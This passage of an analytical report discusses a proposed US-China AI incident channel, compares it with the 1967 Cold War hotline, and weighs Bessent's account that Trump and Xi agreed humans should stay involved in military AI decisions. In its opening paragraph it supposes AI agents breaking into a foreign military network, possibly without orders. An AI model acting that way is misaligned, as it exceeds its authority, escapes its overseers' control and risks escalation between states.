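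The incident channel could be quite useful for preventing misunderstandings. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese military network, Washington could warn Beijing before Beijing drew its own conclusions. The Cold War hotline served a similar purpose in June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the ship.

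In that case Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. China could not easily check a claim that an AI had acted without orders, and the United States would make the same claim if it had ordered the attack. Messages sent through the channel would be more believable if both governments had used it for years to report minor incidents that the other side could investigate. But as Berkowitz points out, it is not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

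It is also unclear whether the dialogue has formally met since the summit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent on November 11 as saying the two countries had launched the dialogue. He may have meant that a first session had taken place or only that the dialogue now existed. Neither government appears to have announced a session in November.

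Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Bessent stressed that this had nothing to do with the competition over who leads.

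This is one official's account of a conversation, so it carries less weight than the matching texts from September. If it is accurate, the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons now extends to many other military decisions, which could lower the risk of a "flash war" between autonomous systems. But Bessent did not say what counts as a major action, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds might count as involved. Neither government could easily verify the other's compliance, because a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other during a crisis.
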